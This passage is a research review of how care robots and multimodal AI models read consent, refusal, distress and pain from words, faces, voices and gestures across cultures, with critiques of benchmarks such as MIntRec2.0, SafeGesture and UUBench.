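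This tendency is not confined to Aboriginal people. Eades argues in *Communicating the Right to Silence to Aboriginal Suspects* that the Gibson ruling matters for other suspects too. Survey researchers use "acquiescence" to mean agreeing with statements regardless of their content. They detect it by including opposites, such as "I am usually happy" and "I am usually sad", and counting how many people agree with both. Sigelman and colleagues (1981) found in *When in Doubt, Say Yes* that people with intellectual disabilities often acquiesced in interviews. Finlay and Lyons (2002) reviewed later work and argued that people also say yes when a question is too complicated, not only because they want to please. This is a reason to simplify the question before drawing conclusions about the person.

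*The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles* (Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues, 2005) compared 19 countries and found less acquiescence in more individualistic ones, as one might expect. It also found less acquiescence where people more readily accept inequalities of power, which doesn't fit a simple theory of deference. Country averages from questionnaires may be a poor guide to what an individual does when an official or a robot is waiting for an answer.

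### Consent while the robot is touching someone

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) brought these questions into robotics in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*. They argue that consent deserves to be studied separately from whether people like a robot or feel comfortable near it. Consent can make an act acceptable that would otherwise violate a social norm, such as touching a stranger's face. They draw on legal ideas to distinguish kinds of consent and identify the capabilities robots would need, but they do not present a tested system.

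An experiment on touch illustrates why comfort and consent should be treated separately. In *Touched by a Robot* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2011), a robotic nurse wiped the forearms of 56 people. The movement was always the same, but the robot told some people that it was cleaning their skin and others that it was comforting them. People responded more favourably to cleaning, so they seem to accept or reject a touch partly because of its purpose. They also tended to respond better when the robot gave no spoken warning, although this result was inconclusive. A designer who aimed only for favourable ratings might remove the warning, which would also remove the person's chance to refuse before contact.

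Permission can also lapse during the act. Suppose a woman agrees to let a robot feed her, and before each spoonful there is a 2% chance that she has had enough. The chance that her yes still holds at the thirtieth spoonful is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Asking aloud before every spoonful would soon become tiresome, so the robot has to keep judging from her behavior whether she still wants to continue.

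Force sensors provide some of this information, but the robot still has to interpret it. Erickson and colleagues (2018) built a dressing robot that predicts how hard a hospital gown will press on someone's arm and adjusts its movements to keep the sleeve from catching. The force may also rise if the person pulls their arm away. A controller built only to prevent snags might then reroute the sleeve and keep dressing someone who is trying to stop it.

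*Feel the Bite* (Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) goes further in distinguishing the causes of contact. Its robot places food inside the mouths of people who can't lean forward to take it. It uses camera images of the mouth and force measurements to try to tell whether contact is accidental, a muscle spasm, a deliberate push of the tongue or a bite. The robot fed 13 people with various mobility impairments. They had chosen to take part and presumably wanted the food, so the study was a better test of safe delivery than of whether the robot could recognise that someone no longer wanted to eat.

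The robot feeding the woman could hold each spoonful a short distance from her lips and wait. If she looks at the spoon and opens her mouth, she probably wants it. But she might be about to speak or yawn, and someone who has spent years in institutions may open their mouth for any spoon. The robot should treat an open mouth as permission for one spoonful at most, and withdraw the spoon if she starts to talk.

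If a person being fed by a robot turns her head, she may be refusing, or she may have heard someone come in. The robot can stop without determining which. Stopping is harder than it sounds because the robot tracks her mouth to deliver food accurately, and the same tracking could make the spoon follow her as she turns away. A head turn should suspend the tracking until she turns back and opens her mouth again.

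A closed mouth may mean she is still chewing, dislikes the food or is full. If she was chewing a moment ago, the robot can wait for her to swallow. If her mouth stays closed after that, it should lower the spoon, as a good nurse would with the hospital patients who refused food by closing their mouths. It should never touch the spoon to her lips to prompt her, since she might open her mouth just to comply, and the robot could no longer tell whether she wanted the food. If she closes her mouth while the spoon is already inside, stopping suddenly could hurt her. The robot should stop pushing, let the spoon move with her, and draw it out gently once she loosens her bite.

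## Distress and calls for help

A woman who keeps her mouth closed when a robot offers her food may have a sore tooth. If the robot lowers the spoon, it respects her refusal but may never detect her pain.

Distress, signs of distress and requests for help can each occur without the others. Someone with a broken hip may lie still and say nothing. Someone asleep may groan with pain without asking for anything. A man with chest pain may ask for a doctor so calmly that his face and voice show no distress. People also call for help with a stuck jar, or wince at a bad joke, when they are not in distress. A robot that waits for a request will miss the person with the broken hip, and one that relies on faces and voices may treat the request for a doctor as routine.

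### Display rules

Whether people show distress depends partly on display rules, the norms they learn about when and how to show feeling. Matsumoto's *Culture and Emotional Expression* lists six things a person can do with a feeling: show it unchanged, show less of it, show more, show nothing, combine it with another expression, or mask it with one. If a man's knee hurts as a robot straightens his leg, he might grimace freely, wince slightly, exaggerate so that the robot stops, keep a blank face, add an apologetic smile to the grimace, or only smile. The strength of his expression matches the strength of his pain only if he grimaces freely.

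The classic evidence for display rules comes from Wallace Friesen's 1972 doctoral experiment, supervised by Paul Ekman. Japanese and American students watched unpleasant films while a hidden camera recorded their faces. When alone, the two groups showed much the same negative expressions, and the frequencies of different emotions on their faces correlated at 0.88 between the groups. In the usual account, the Japanese students smiled to mask their feelings when a higher-status experimenter was with them, while the Americans did not.

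Crivelli and Fridlund say in *Inside-Out* that this account leaves out a condition. The students first watched alone, then with the experimenter, and finally while the experimenter interviewed them during a replay. Crivelli and Fridlund report that the groups differed only during the interview. Ekman replied in 2017 that the differences appeared when students watched with the authority figure, but Crivelli and Fridlund say this contradicts Friesen's dissertation. The detail matters because a student who smiles while answering questions may simply be polite to the interviewer. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) still summarises the experiment as having two conditions.

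The two groups may also not have felt the same about the films or about being in an experiment. Ekman accepted in 1997 that people may follow display rules even when alone, so solitary expressions can't serve as a culture-free baseline. Kappas (2013), in *Social regulation of emotion*, objects to using display rules as an explanation after the fact. If a researcher counts an expected expression as support for a theory and blames a display rule whenever the expression is missing, no result can count against the theory.

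The evidence for display rules does not depend on this one experiment. Matsumoto describes a 2001 study in which people with a more collectivist outlook, who give more weight to their group, masked both negative and positive feelings in front of a higher-status experimenter. By contrast, *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions* paired people with a friend, relative or partner and found no sign that company specifically suppressed negative expressions. Familiarity may explain the difference, although the second study did not include strangers for comparison.

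It isn't clear what kind of company people consider a robot to be. An older man might groan freely in front of a robot he regards as an appliance, but hide his pain if he knows its camera sends reports to his daughter.

### Whether faces reveal a person's state

The argument about the films is part of a wider disagreement. According to Ekman's basic emotion theory, a few emotions, such as fear and anger, each produce a characteristic expression in all humans, and display rules explain much of the cultural variation. Fridlund (2015), in *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, argues that people use facial expressions to influence what others do next. In his view, a sad or pained face recruits help, whatever the person feels. In one study he cites, people matched the classic photographs to descriptions such as "back off or I'll attack" as well as to words such as "anger",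 with equal success.

Fridlund found in experiments that people's smiles varied with their audience, even when they were alone and only believed that a friend was taking part elsewhere. If pained faces work the same way, someone who doesn't see a robot as a possible helper may show it less pain than they would show a nurse.

Matsumoto and a colleague found some of the best evidence for shared expressions in photographs of 84 judo athletes from 35 countries, taken as they won or lost medal matches at the 2004 Olympics. Winners were much more likely to smile, and only one of the 42 losers did. They found no significant differences between athletes from North America and Western Europe, East Asia, and the rest of the world. At the Paralympics, blind judo athletes moved their facial muscles in almost the same patterns as the sighted ones, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Some had been blind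 from birth, so they could not have learned these expressions by watching others.

The losing athletes shared no single expression. Some looked sad, contemptuous, disgusted or afraid, and others had no expression. By the medal ceremony, 54 of 56 athletes were smiling, including silver medallists who had just lost. Someone who saw only the ceremony could easily have missed their disappointment.

Spontaneous faces are also less clear than the posed ones in textbooks. Matsumoto's team measured this with a score,

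clarity = a ÷ (p + x)

where a is the number of observed muscle movements that belong to the predicted emotion, p is the number in the full textbook expression, and x is the number of other movements. A complete expression with nothing added scores 1. The athletes averaged 0.53 at the end of their matches. Observers in the United States, Japan and Britain agreed more often on the emotion when the score was higher. Talking or straining adds unrelated movements, so a robot that helps people stand up will often see unclear faces.

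Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of how people produce expressions and concluded that spontaneous expressions are largely shared across cultures, while posed ones vary more. Athletes' first reactions were similar across cultures, but in the seconds that followed, those from collectivist countries masked their feelings more. Camera footage of the first reaction may therefore be more informative than later footage. Three of the four studies in natural settings used athletes from the same Games, so the evidence is less varied than the number of studies suggests.

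A much larger study, by Alan Cowen and colleagues in 2021, used software to measure 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each kind tended to appear in particular situations, and these associations were about 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. However, the software had learned to label expressions from human raters, and the videos showed what was happening around people but not what they felt.

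Even if people everywhere make similar faces in similar situations, a face might not reveal a specific state. In research covered by Gallant and colleagues' review, American, Chinese and Japanese 11-month-olds reacted in largely similar ways to two situations: an adult holding their arms, meant to anger them, and a growling gorilla, meant to frighten them. But the researchers found no clear relationship between either emotion and a specific facial expression.

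A 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reached a similar conclusion about adults. People scowl when angry more often than chance, but they often express anger in other ways, and they also scowl when concentrating. A system that infers anger from a scowl will therefore miss some angry people and mistake concentration for anger in others. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in faces.

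### Groans, screams and laughter

The same disagreement extends to wordless sounds. In 2010, Disa Sauter and colleagues tested English listeners and the Himba, a people in remote parts of Namibia. Listeners heard a short story about an emotion, then chose which of two sounds matched it. Each group recognised the other's basic emotions, such as fear and anger, but reliably recognised most positive emotions only within its own group.

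Maria Gendron and colleagues later asked Himba listeners to describe in their own words the sounds English speakers made. According to Cosme and colleagues, the Himba recognised only amusement above chance, while Americans recognised all nine emotions. Cosme's team cautions that schooling, income and language may have contributed to this gap. Gendron's team argued that listeners in such experiments may mainly detect whether a sound is pleasant or unpleasant. In a 2015 reply, Sauter's team reported that Himba listeners could still choose the right sound when both options were negative.

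The methods probably explain part of the conflict, since Sauter's listeners had only two sounds to choose from. A robot has no such shortlist, but to pause at the right time it may only need to tell unpleasant sounds from pleasant ones, which both teams think listeners can do.

Distress is hard to identify by sound. In *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations*, 28 Swedish listeners sorted sounds by actors from India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States into nine negative emotions. They identified disgust 63% of the time but distress only 33%, which was well above the 11% expected from guessing. They often mistook distress for sadness when the actors were from India or Kenya, and for fear when the actors were from Singapore or the United States. A robot that checks on people whenever it classifies a sound as distress, sadness or fear would make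 fewer serious mistakes than one that responds only to distress. The sounds were acted, though, and *Vocal communication across cultures* suggests that deliberate sounds may be harder to identify across distant cultures than spontaneous ones.

Laughter is not a reliable sign that a person is fine. Someone who laughs while a robot washes their feet, for example, may want the robot to stop. *Recognition of emotions in German laughter across cultures* used recordings of people laughing at videos or while being tickled. The 161 listeners heard 30% of the tickling laughs as joy.

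A robot probably can't work out where a person comes from by hearing them cheer, sigh or make similar sounds. In *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage*, Dutch listeners could not reliably tell whether the people making these sounds were from the Netherlands, elsewhere in Europe or further away.

Both sides of the debate over how voices and faces express emotion accept that culture affects expression and that people can show a feeling they don't have. They disagree about whether each basic emotion has its own evolved expression, which culture modifies, or whether expressions depend on the situation and on what people have learned.

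To settle this, researchers would need to measure what people feel without relying on their expressions. They could then predict when display rules should apply, record spontaneous reactions in several remote communities, and ask local people to describe those reactions in their own words. Fear and sadness are hard to measure this way because no independent test establishes who is feeling them. Pain is somewhat easier because a researcher can control a probe's temperature, although the same heat hurts some people more than others.

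### Recognising pain

People in different cultures seem to expect similar facial expressions from someone in pain. Chen, Crivelli and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct facial expressions represent pain and pleasure across cultures*, tested 40 Western and 40 East Asian observers. Each watched 3,600 short animations of a face making random combinations of movements, and said whether each one looked like pain, orgasm or neither. The researchers used the answers to work out which movements each observer associated with pain and with orgasm.

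The imagined pain faces were much alike in both groups, with lowered brows, raised cheeks, a wrinkled nose, a raised upper lip and stretched lips. The imagined pleasure faces had wide eyes and an open mouth in the Western group, but a smile in the East Asian group. People in both cultures could easily tell the pain faces from the pleasure faces.

Chen and colleagues note that observational studies have reported indistinguishable facial expressions in people in pain and people having an orgasm. The experiment therefore shows what observers look for, which may be clearer than the expressions people actually make. Kunz, Peter and colleagues (2013), in *Pain and Disgust*, found a similar overlap when they applied heat to 60 people and showed them disgusting pictures. Nearly the same facial movements appeared in both conditions, though in different strengths and combinations. A man who grimaces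 while a robot cleans his wound may be in pain or may dislike the look of it.

Observers can also be worse at recognising pain in some groups. In experiments that Peter Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues published in 2019, White participants needed a more intense expression to see pain in a Black face than in a White one. *The Delaware Pain Database* provides material for studying such bias. It tested 11 computer-generated pained expressions on a Black face, and raters recognised all but one as pain. Those faces averaged 4.32 for painfulness, compared with 4.85 in an earlier survey of the same expressions, but the surveys used different raters, so the gap does not measure bias.

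Many automatic pain detectors locate points on a face, estimate muscle movements from them and convert these into a pain score. A detector trained on human raters' scores can learn their biases. Errors in locating the facial points also carry through to the pain score. In 2019, Babak Taati and colleagues found that software for locating these points was less accurate for older adults with dementia than for healthy older adults. Newer software may do better, but developers should test it on people with dementia, who are more likely to depend on it because they may be unable to say that something hurts.

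### Emergencies mistaken for celebrations

Sometimes the evidence of danger is in the surroundings, not in anyone's face or voice. *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine vision-language models on 67 pictures of festival fires, such as those of Guy Fawkes Night in Britain and Sadeh in Iran, and ten pictures of emergencies, such as wildfires and burning buildings. Each model identified 70% to 100% of the emergencies, and together they made about ten errors in 90 answers. One version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL mistook a wildfire for Guy Fawkes Night, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mistook an emergency for the Spanish festival of Las Fallas.

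Yu and colleagues deliberately encouraged these errors, as a stress test, by asking models for "the cultural event or tradition shown in this image". They did not try a neutral prompt, so the results don't show how often models make the mistake without that encouragement. The paper is also inconsistent, reporting a score of 0% for GPT-4o on the Torch Festival of China's Yi people but printing an example in which GPT-4o names that festival correctly. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

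A robot's instructions can contain similar assumptions. A robot told that it is serving guests at a birthday party may interpret shouting and flames as part of the fun, or mistake choking for laughter. It could separately check whether anyone needs help, using a prompt that doesn't mention the party. But a prompt that tells the model to look for emergencies could bias it toward false alarms, such as interrupting the party when someone lights the candles.

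### "I'm fine"

Suppose a robot is helping an older woman up from a chair. Halfway up, she stiffens and holds her breath. When the robot asks if she is all right, she smiles and says, "I'm fine."

She may mean that nothing hurts, that it hurts but she wants to continue, or that she doesn't want a fuss. If she was brought up not to trouble others with her pain, she might give the same answer each time. Her smile doesn't show which she means, even if it reaches her eyes. Ekman and colleagues treated smiles that raise the cheeks and crinkle the eyes as a sign of real enjoyment, but Crivelli and Fridlund report that people can fake these smiles and also produce them in response to intense, unpleasant stimulation. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, observers in both cultures also imagined a face in pain as having raised cheeks.

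Her stiffening and held breath are useful signs because people probably find them harder to control than their words or smiles, and the robot can detect them when her face is out of view. But people often tense up and hold their breath just from the effort of standing or the fear of falling, so the robot should not count the two signs as independent evidence of pain.

Force sensors might show that she is putting little weight on her left leg. This is a more specific sign of pain, because effort alone would probably not affect one leg so much more than the other, though she may have favoured that leg for years. Comparing this attempt with her previous ones would reveal a change, but not a hip that has hurt since before the robot arrived, because the robot would have learned to treat her pained way of standing as normal.

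Better sensors would reduce errors, but the designer would still have to choose how readily the robot raises an alarm. Suppose a user feels pain in 5 of every 100 attempts to stand. A detector that flags 80% of the painful attempts and 10% of the others would catch four, miss one, and raise nine or ten false alarms.

If a robot helping a woman stand misses her pain, it might keep pulling on an injured hip. If this happens often, she may also stop showing pain. False alarms also do harm. An abrupt stop halfway up could make her fall. If the robot calls a carer each time, the carer may start to ignore it, and she may decide that getting up is not worth the trouble. A single alarm threshold would also affect people unequally. A threshold that suits people who express pain freely would miss more pain in people who hide it. Lowering it enough to catch hidden pain would cause more false alarms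 for people who groan whenever they stand.

In this case, the robot should stop lifting but keep supporting her weight. Asking "Are you all right?" again will probably get the same answer, so it could ask, "Do you want to sit back down?" Sitting down does her little harm even if she says yes only to be agreeable.

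## How well models recognise intent from words, voice and body

Multimodal intent recognition is the task of working out what someone wants from their words, voice and body together. These may point to different intents, as when a woman stiffens halfway out of a chair, smiles and says "I'm fine". Researchers usually test a model on this task by giving it a short video clip and a list of possible intents.

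### One clip and a fixed list

*MIntRec* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) was the first benchmark of this kind, with 2,224 clips from *Superstore*, an American sitcom set in a large shop. The average clip lasts 2.4 seconds and contains seven words. Five students watched every clip and chose from 20 intents, such as "complain", "thank", "joke" and "ask for help". The benchmark includes only clips on which at least three students agreed.

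To classify a clip, a model first converts each modality into numbers separately. In the original design, a language model encodes the transcript, an object detector encodes the part of each frame that shows the speaker, and a speech model encodes the sound. A fusion step then combines the three, and the model picks the intent with the highest score:

ŷ = argmaxₖ gₖ(F(z_text, z_audio, z_video))

Each z is an encoded modality, F is the fusion step, gₖ is the score for intent k, and ŷ is the intent the model predicts. Fusion methods differ mainly in how the modalities influence one another. MulT, for example, adjusts the features of each modality using the others, so a laugh can change how the model represents the words around it. Accuracy is the share of test clips on which ŷ matches the students' label.

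*MIntRec2.0* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger successor to *MIntRec*, with 15,040 utterances from *Superstore*, *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Of these, 9,304 have one of 30 intents, and the other 5,736 fit none of them. The ten new intents include "refuse". Six students labelled the clips, three to each clip, and a label needed two matching votes. Even people found the task hard, matching the official label 71% of the time after studying a small share of the training clips. ChatGPT was then more than 30 percentage points behind.

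The format handles some replies badly. If a care robot offers to wash a woman's hair and she answers, "Well, that's kind of you, but my neighbour's coming at eleven," she is thanking, informing, explaining and refusing. MIntRec2.0 lists all four intents but allows only one label per clip. The researchers also cut the clips at the start and end of each line of dialogue, so the informative half-second before her answer would be missing, and a silent shake of the head would not be included at all. They also discarded clips on which the students disagreed, which makes the test even easier because those are probably the moments when a robot should ask for clarification.

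### How much the words give away

A model can do well on these datasets without using the speaker's voice or body. In *Text Takes Over*, Mullick, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that the best of 17 set-ups was Mistral 7B, a small language model that received only the transcript. They then removed the clips whose intent could be identified from the words alone and tested the models again.

| Model | Input | MIntRec, all clips | MIntRec2.0, all clips | MIntRec, after removal | MIntRec2.0, after removal |
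|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Words | 82.9% | 65.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| BERT | Words | 70.8% | 57.1% | 16.7% | 18.5% |
| SDIF | Words, sound, video | 72.8% | 58.6% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4o | Words | 60.4% | 42.1% | 44.9% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o | Words and six still frames | 59.5% | 41.8% | 52.9% | 30.5% |

Mistral outperforms GPT-4o partly because Mullick and colleagues trained it on the datasets, while they gave GPT-4o only a few examples in its prompt. With the same kind of prompt and without that training, a version of Mistral scored 64.3% on MIntRec and 39.8% on MIntRec2.0, much closer to GPT-4o. BERT and SDIF make a fairer comparison, because SDIF adds sound and video to a model of BERT's type and the researchers trained both. Adding them raised the score by 2 points on one dataset and 1.5 on the other.

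Mullick and colleagues gave multimodal models every combination of text, sound and video, and looked for the smallest combination that produced the right answer for each clip. That combination included text for 91% of clips in MIntRec and 94% in MIntRec2.0. Human annotators also judged the words sufficient for just over 80% of a sample from each dataset. For example, someone who says "I'm so sorry" is nearly always apologising. The human judgments suggest that the models' reliance on text isn't just a weakness of the models. But the clips come from sitcoms, whose writers have good reason to convey the plot through dialogue, so the finding is better evidence about these datasets than about how people talk at home.

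The removal step discarded every clip that at least two of three models could classify from words alone, which was about three quarters of MIntRec and just over half of MIntRec2.0. Accuracy was bound to fall because this left the clips on which text models fail. Some of those clips may simply have doubtful labels. Smaller training sets explain only a little of the drop, since Mistral still scored 72.2% on MIntRec and 59.3% on MIntRec2.0 when the researchers cut the datasets to the same size at random.

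Adding six still frames made almost no difference to GPT-4o's accuracy on the full datasets, but on the harder clips it raised accuracy by 8 points on MIntRec and 4.5 on MIntRec2.0. The MIntRec gain amounts to about nine clips, but both gains suggest that pictures help when the words are ambiguous. For example, a text model took "Great job" as praise when the speaker was taunting someone. GPT-4o received no sound, so its results don't show how much tone would have added.

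Extra input can also cause errors. When one multimodal model received the line "cease fire! cease fire!" with frames from the shop, it replied that the image contained no such dialogue.

### Seventeen refusals

"Refuse" is the most important intent for a robot with hands to recognise, but it is one of the rarest in MIntRec2.0, with 94 clips. Judging from the percentages Mullick and colleagues report, only 17 of those clips were in the test set.

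| Input | Model | Refusals recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Mistral 7B | 58.8% |
| Words | GPT-4o | 52.9% |
| Words | Claude 3 Haiku | 47.1% |
| Words | Llama 2 7B | 41.2% |
| Words | Llama 2 13B | 35.3% |
| Words | Llama 3 8B | 29.4% |
| Words | BERT | 14.1% |
| Words | Qwen2.5 7B | 0% |
| Words and six still frames | GPT-4o | 52.9% |
| Words and six still frames | Claude 3 Haiku | 52.9% |
| Words, sound, video | MISA | 23.5% |
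| Words, sound, video | SDIF | 22.3% |
| Words, sound, video | MulT | 12.9% |
| Words, sound, video | MAG-BERT | 10.6% |

The best model missed seven of the 17 refusals. Still frames helped Claude recognise one more refusal but did not help GPT-4o. With so few clips, GPT-4o's 9 out of 17 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 74%. The figures are also unstable: Qwen recognised none of the 17 at first, but 10 of the remaining 14 after the researchers removed the easy clips and retrained it.

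The removal step gives a steadier estimate because it covered all 94 refusals. For 22% of the refusals, at least two of the three models identified the intent correctly from words alone, compared with 59% of the clips labelled "agree" and 95% of those labelled "thank". A robot with this imbalance would recognise permission much more often than refusal. The rarity of refusals is probably part of the reason, since the models had nearly four times as many examples of agreeing to learn from, and they also did poorly on the equally rare "warn" and "invite".

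Without words, MulT recognised no refusals. The hospital patients who closed their mouths or pulled their hands away are evidence that refusals can show in the body. MulT still recognised 41% of the clips labelled "oppose" without words, so it may have labelled some refusals "oppose" too. That error would be tolerable in a robot. Labelling a refusal "agree" would be far worse, but both errors lower an accuracy score by the same amount.

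### Naming a gesture and acting on it

In *SafeGesture*, Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026) tested whether models can choose the right response to a gesture once they have recognised it. They used 100 photographs of each of six gestures: an open palm, a fist, a pointing finger, a thumbs-up, a finger in front of the lips, and the "call me" sign with thumb and little finger extended. They paired every photograph with eight written scenarios, making 4,800 questions. Seven of the scenarios were a crane lifting a load, a factory robot, a road with moving traffic, a pedestrian crossing, a hospital ward, a room in a care home, and a living room, and the eighth gave no context.

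For each question, the model named the gesture and chose one of five actions: stop at once, slow down or pay attention, get help, do nothing, or verify because the evidence is insufficient.

| Model | Gesture named correctly | Right action | Times it chose "verify" (correct answer 1,200 times) | Calls for help recognised (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 53.3% | 1,276 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 84.9% | 39.5% | 16 | 0 |
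| InternVL2 8B | 64.2% | 46.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 50.5% | 32.4% | 0 | 43 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 45.8% | 32.9% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o almost always recognised the gesture but chose the wrong action nearly half the time. Replacing the photograph with a written description of the gesture raised GPT-4o's score by only 2.9 points, and no other model gained more than 3.2, so better vision would hardly have helped. Qwen recognised the finger on the lips 97.8% of the time but chose the right action for it 1% of the time, because the right action was usually "verify" and Qwen almost never gave that answer.

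GPT-4o tended to err by doing too little. In 20.4% of all cases it recognised the gesture but failed to intervene when the answer key required it, and in 2.9% it intervened needlessly. All 200 calls for help came from someone alone in a hospital ward or care home making the "call me" sign. GPT-4o missed 102 of them, each time answering that no action was necessary. Qwen tended to do too much, intervening needlessly in 33.1% of cases. GPT-4o chose "verify", which expresses doubt, about as often as it should have, but its scores imply that fewer than half of those choices were correct.

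Simple rules that ignore the photograph did better than the models. Always giving the most common answer scores 58.3% when chosen by scenario and 62.5% when chosen by gesture. These rules had an advantage, because the researchers derived both from the answer key, which no model had seen. The comparison with GPT-4o is also uncertain, because the answers to the 4,800 questions come from only 48 decisions about which action fits which gesture and scenario. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's score of 53.3% runs from 40.3% to 66.1%. GPT-4o scored 52.6 on macro-F1, which gives the five actions equal weight, against 37.3 for the scenario rule and 51.0 for the gesture rule.

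The answer key deserves as much scrutiny as the models. Kim and colleagues settled it by consensus with a faculty member and two doctoral students, and did not measure how other people would answer. They acknowledge that it can't cover every cultural convention. A viewer would take the "call me" sign as a request for help only if it made them think of a telephone, and a very similar hand shape is a friendly greeting in Hawaii.

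In the living room scenario, the correct response to all six gestures is to do nothing, even for a raised open palm. That may be reasonable for a camera watching a quiet room, but it would be wrong for a robot carrying away someone's letters, which should stop. GPT-4o's score of 99.7% in this scenario is therefore no evidence that it would stop when someone raises a palm. It scored 17.2% in the care home scenario, where the correct responses vary.

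All five models are from 2024 or early 2025, and the photographs contain no movement. The error rates are weak evidence of how current models perform, but the gap between naming a gesture and acting on it is worth measuring in any new model.

### Responding to a face or a glance

An embodied assistant also has to respond usefully to what it sees. *UUBench* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine on-screen avatars that hold spoken conversations. Each avatar responded to the same 216 clips of people talking. In one clip, a speaker who has just quit a regular job says "now I'm dead", and an avatar asks whether that is a joke instead of responding to the distress.

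Annotators had written down what each speaker wanted and marked the cues that supported their reading, in four categories of sound and four of sight. An automated judge then scored each reply from −3 to 3 on how well it met the need that each category of cue conveyed. The overall score for a reply is a weighted average,

s = Σₖ wₖxₖ

where xₖ is the score for category k, and the weight wₖ is larger when the cues in that category are closer to the evidence the annotators wrote down.

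All nine avatars scored above zero for the quality of their replies, from 1.01 to 2.03, on criteria such as naturalness and appropriateness. Eight of the nine also scored above zero for responding to the purpose of the speaker's words, such as asking a question or complaining. But all nine averaged below zero for responding to needs that speakers showed through the face, gaze, head or hands. Emma, the avatar with the best quality score, was not the best at meeting needs, so a fluent and lifelike manner is a poor guide to how well a system recognises what a speaker needs.

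The negative scores were small, between −0.02 and −0.35. Zero means an ordinary reply that fits the cue, so the typical response to a visible cue was slightly worse than ordinary. A bigger concern is that the judge may miss the same subtle expressions as the avatars do, because it works from descriptions that other AI models write after looking at silent frames. Pan and colleagues have not yet checked its scores against human ratings. The nine results are also not fully independent, because one language model wrote the replies for four of the avatars.

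Li, Hung and Raman's GesBench (2026) focuses on how an interpretation changes as someone speaks, which is relevant to a robot that must decide before a sentence ends. According to Pan and colleagues, it has 6,208 clips, and for 590 of them annotators described what the speaker intended, how a listener might respond, and why they thought so. Researchers can use these written reasons to check whether a model relied on the same movement as the annotators or reached the right answer by luck.

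More recent models seem to have caught up with people in using sound but not in using sight. *FriendBench* (2026) asks people and models to judge how familiar two speakers are with each other. The strongest models matched the human crowd's accuracy, but their best score was 66.7% whether they had sound alone or sound and video, while people did better with the video. Those models also leaned towards answering "stranger". A robot that similarly failed to use video might follow a conversation well but gain nothing from the speaker's raised hand. Researchers are still developing tests of such combinations, and *Social Signal Bench* (2026) evaluates signals that occur together in video and audio.

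Li, Gao and colleagues, in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, found that models often choose an object because it is close or eye-catching rather than because the finger is aimed at it. If a user says "get rid of that" and points past a bright cereal box to an old carton, a model that makes this mistake may throw out the cereal. The test uses the view of a person wearing smart glasses, who sees their own hand from behind. A robot usually faces the person, so it would need separate testing.

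### A robot at the entrance of a drugstore

Most of these tests use recordings of people who were not interacting with a machine. In *Breaking the 15% Barrier*, Yano, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) instead observed real customers at a Japanese drugstore, where they placed a 30-centimetre humanoid robot at the entrance for six days. A remote operator watched through a camera, spoke through the robot and controlled its gestures.

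Of the robot's 2,178 utterances, 334 (15.3%) were responses to something a customer did rather than said. The most common triggers were approaching, watching from a distance and waving. A speech-only system would not have responded to these actions. The proportion will be different in a home, where people already know the robot and rarely need to attract its attention.

The researchers trained a small model to recognise nine of the behaviours from video. It did well on large movements, such as approaching, but found only 54% of nods. They then gave the small model's output and the preceding conversation to a language model, and compared its replies with the operator's. The two replies had the same purpose, such as greeting someone or offering information, 49.1% of the time. A system that always greeted people would have matched the operator's purpose 44.0% of the time.

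Half the replies had a different purpose from the operator's, but many of them may still have been good. When someone walks up to a robot, both "Hello" and "Can I help you find something?" are sensible. The score measures how closely replies resemble one operator's, and nobody asked the customers what they had wanted.

General models were too slow for Yano and colleagues, who wanted a response within about a second. Gemini 3.5 Flash took an average of 6.6 seconds to describe a two-second clip, and the lighter Flash Lite took 2.5. A six-second delay is awkward when someone greets a robot and dangerous when someone is pushing it away. The small model ran about eight times a second, so a home robot may need a fast, crude detector that can halt a movement while a slower model works out what the person meant.

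### Whose behaviour the tests contain

These tests draw on a narrow range of people and situations.

| Test | Whose behaviour | Who decided the right answer | Does anyone refuse a robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIntRec and MIntRec2.0 | Actors in American sitcoms | Five students, then six | No, characters refuse one another |
| SafeGesture | People in photographs from a public collection of hand gestures | The researchers, a faculty member and two doctoral students | Only on paper, when a palm beside a factory robot means "stop" |
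| UUBench | Speakers from four video collections | Annotators, then an automated judge | No, the avatars respond to recordings |
| Drugstore robot | Customers of one shop in Japan | A remote operator, whose replies annotators classified | Perhaps, but no category records it |

In the drugstore, the robot spoke 32 times in response to customers walking away and 16 times in response to customers passing without looking at it. Some of these customers were probably declining to talk. When someone walked away, the operator usually replied with a social phrase such as a goodbye, but occasionally invited them to keep talking. The data have no category for refusal, so they can't show whether those invitations were unwelcome.

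None of the four projects reports separate scores for people from different cultures, and the sitcom and drugstore data have little cultural variation to compare. *Social Genome* (2025), a benchmark that requires models to explain their reasoning about social situations, has the same limitation. Its videos are all in English, its annotators had to be proficient in English, and the paper calls for data from more cultures.

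The annotators' own culture also affects the labels. The MIntRec datasets come from a team based in Beijing, whose student annotators qualified by their proficiency in English. If most of them grew up in China, the labels partly reflect how outsiders interpret American acting, and the in-group advantage suggests that American viewers would have disagreed with some of the labels.

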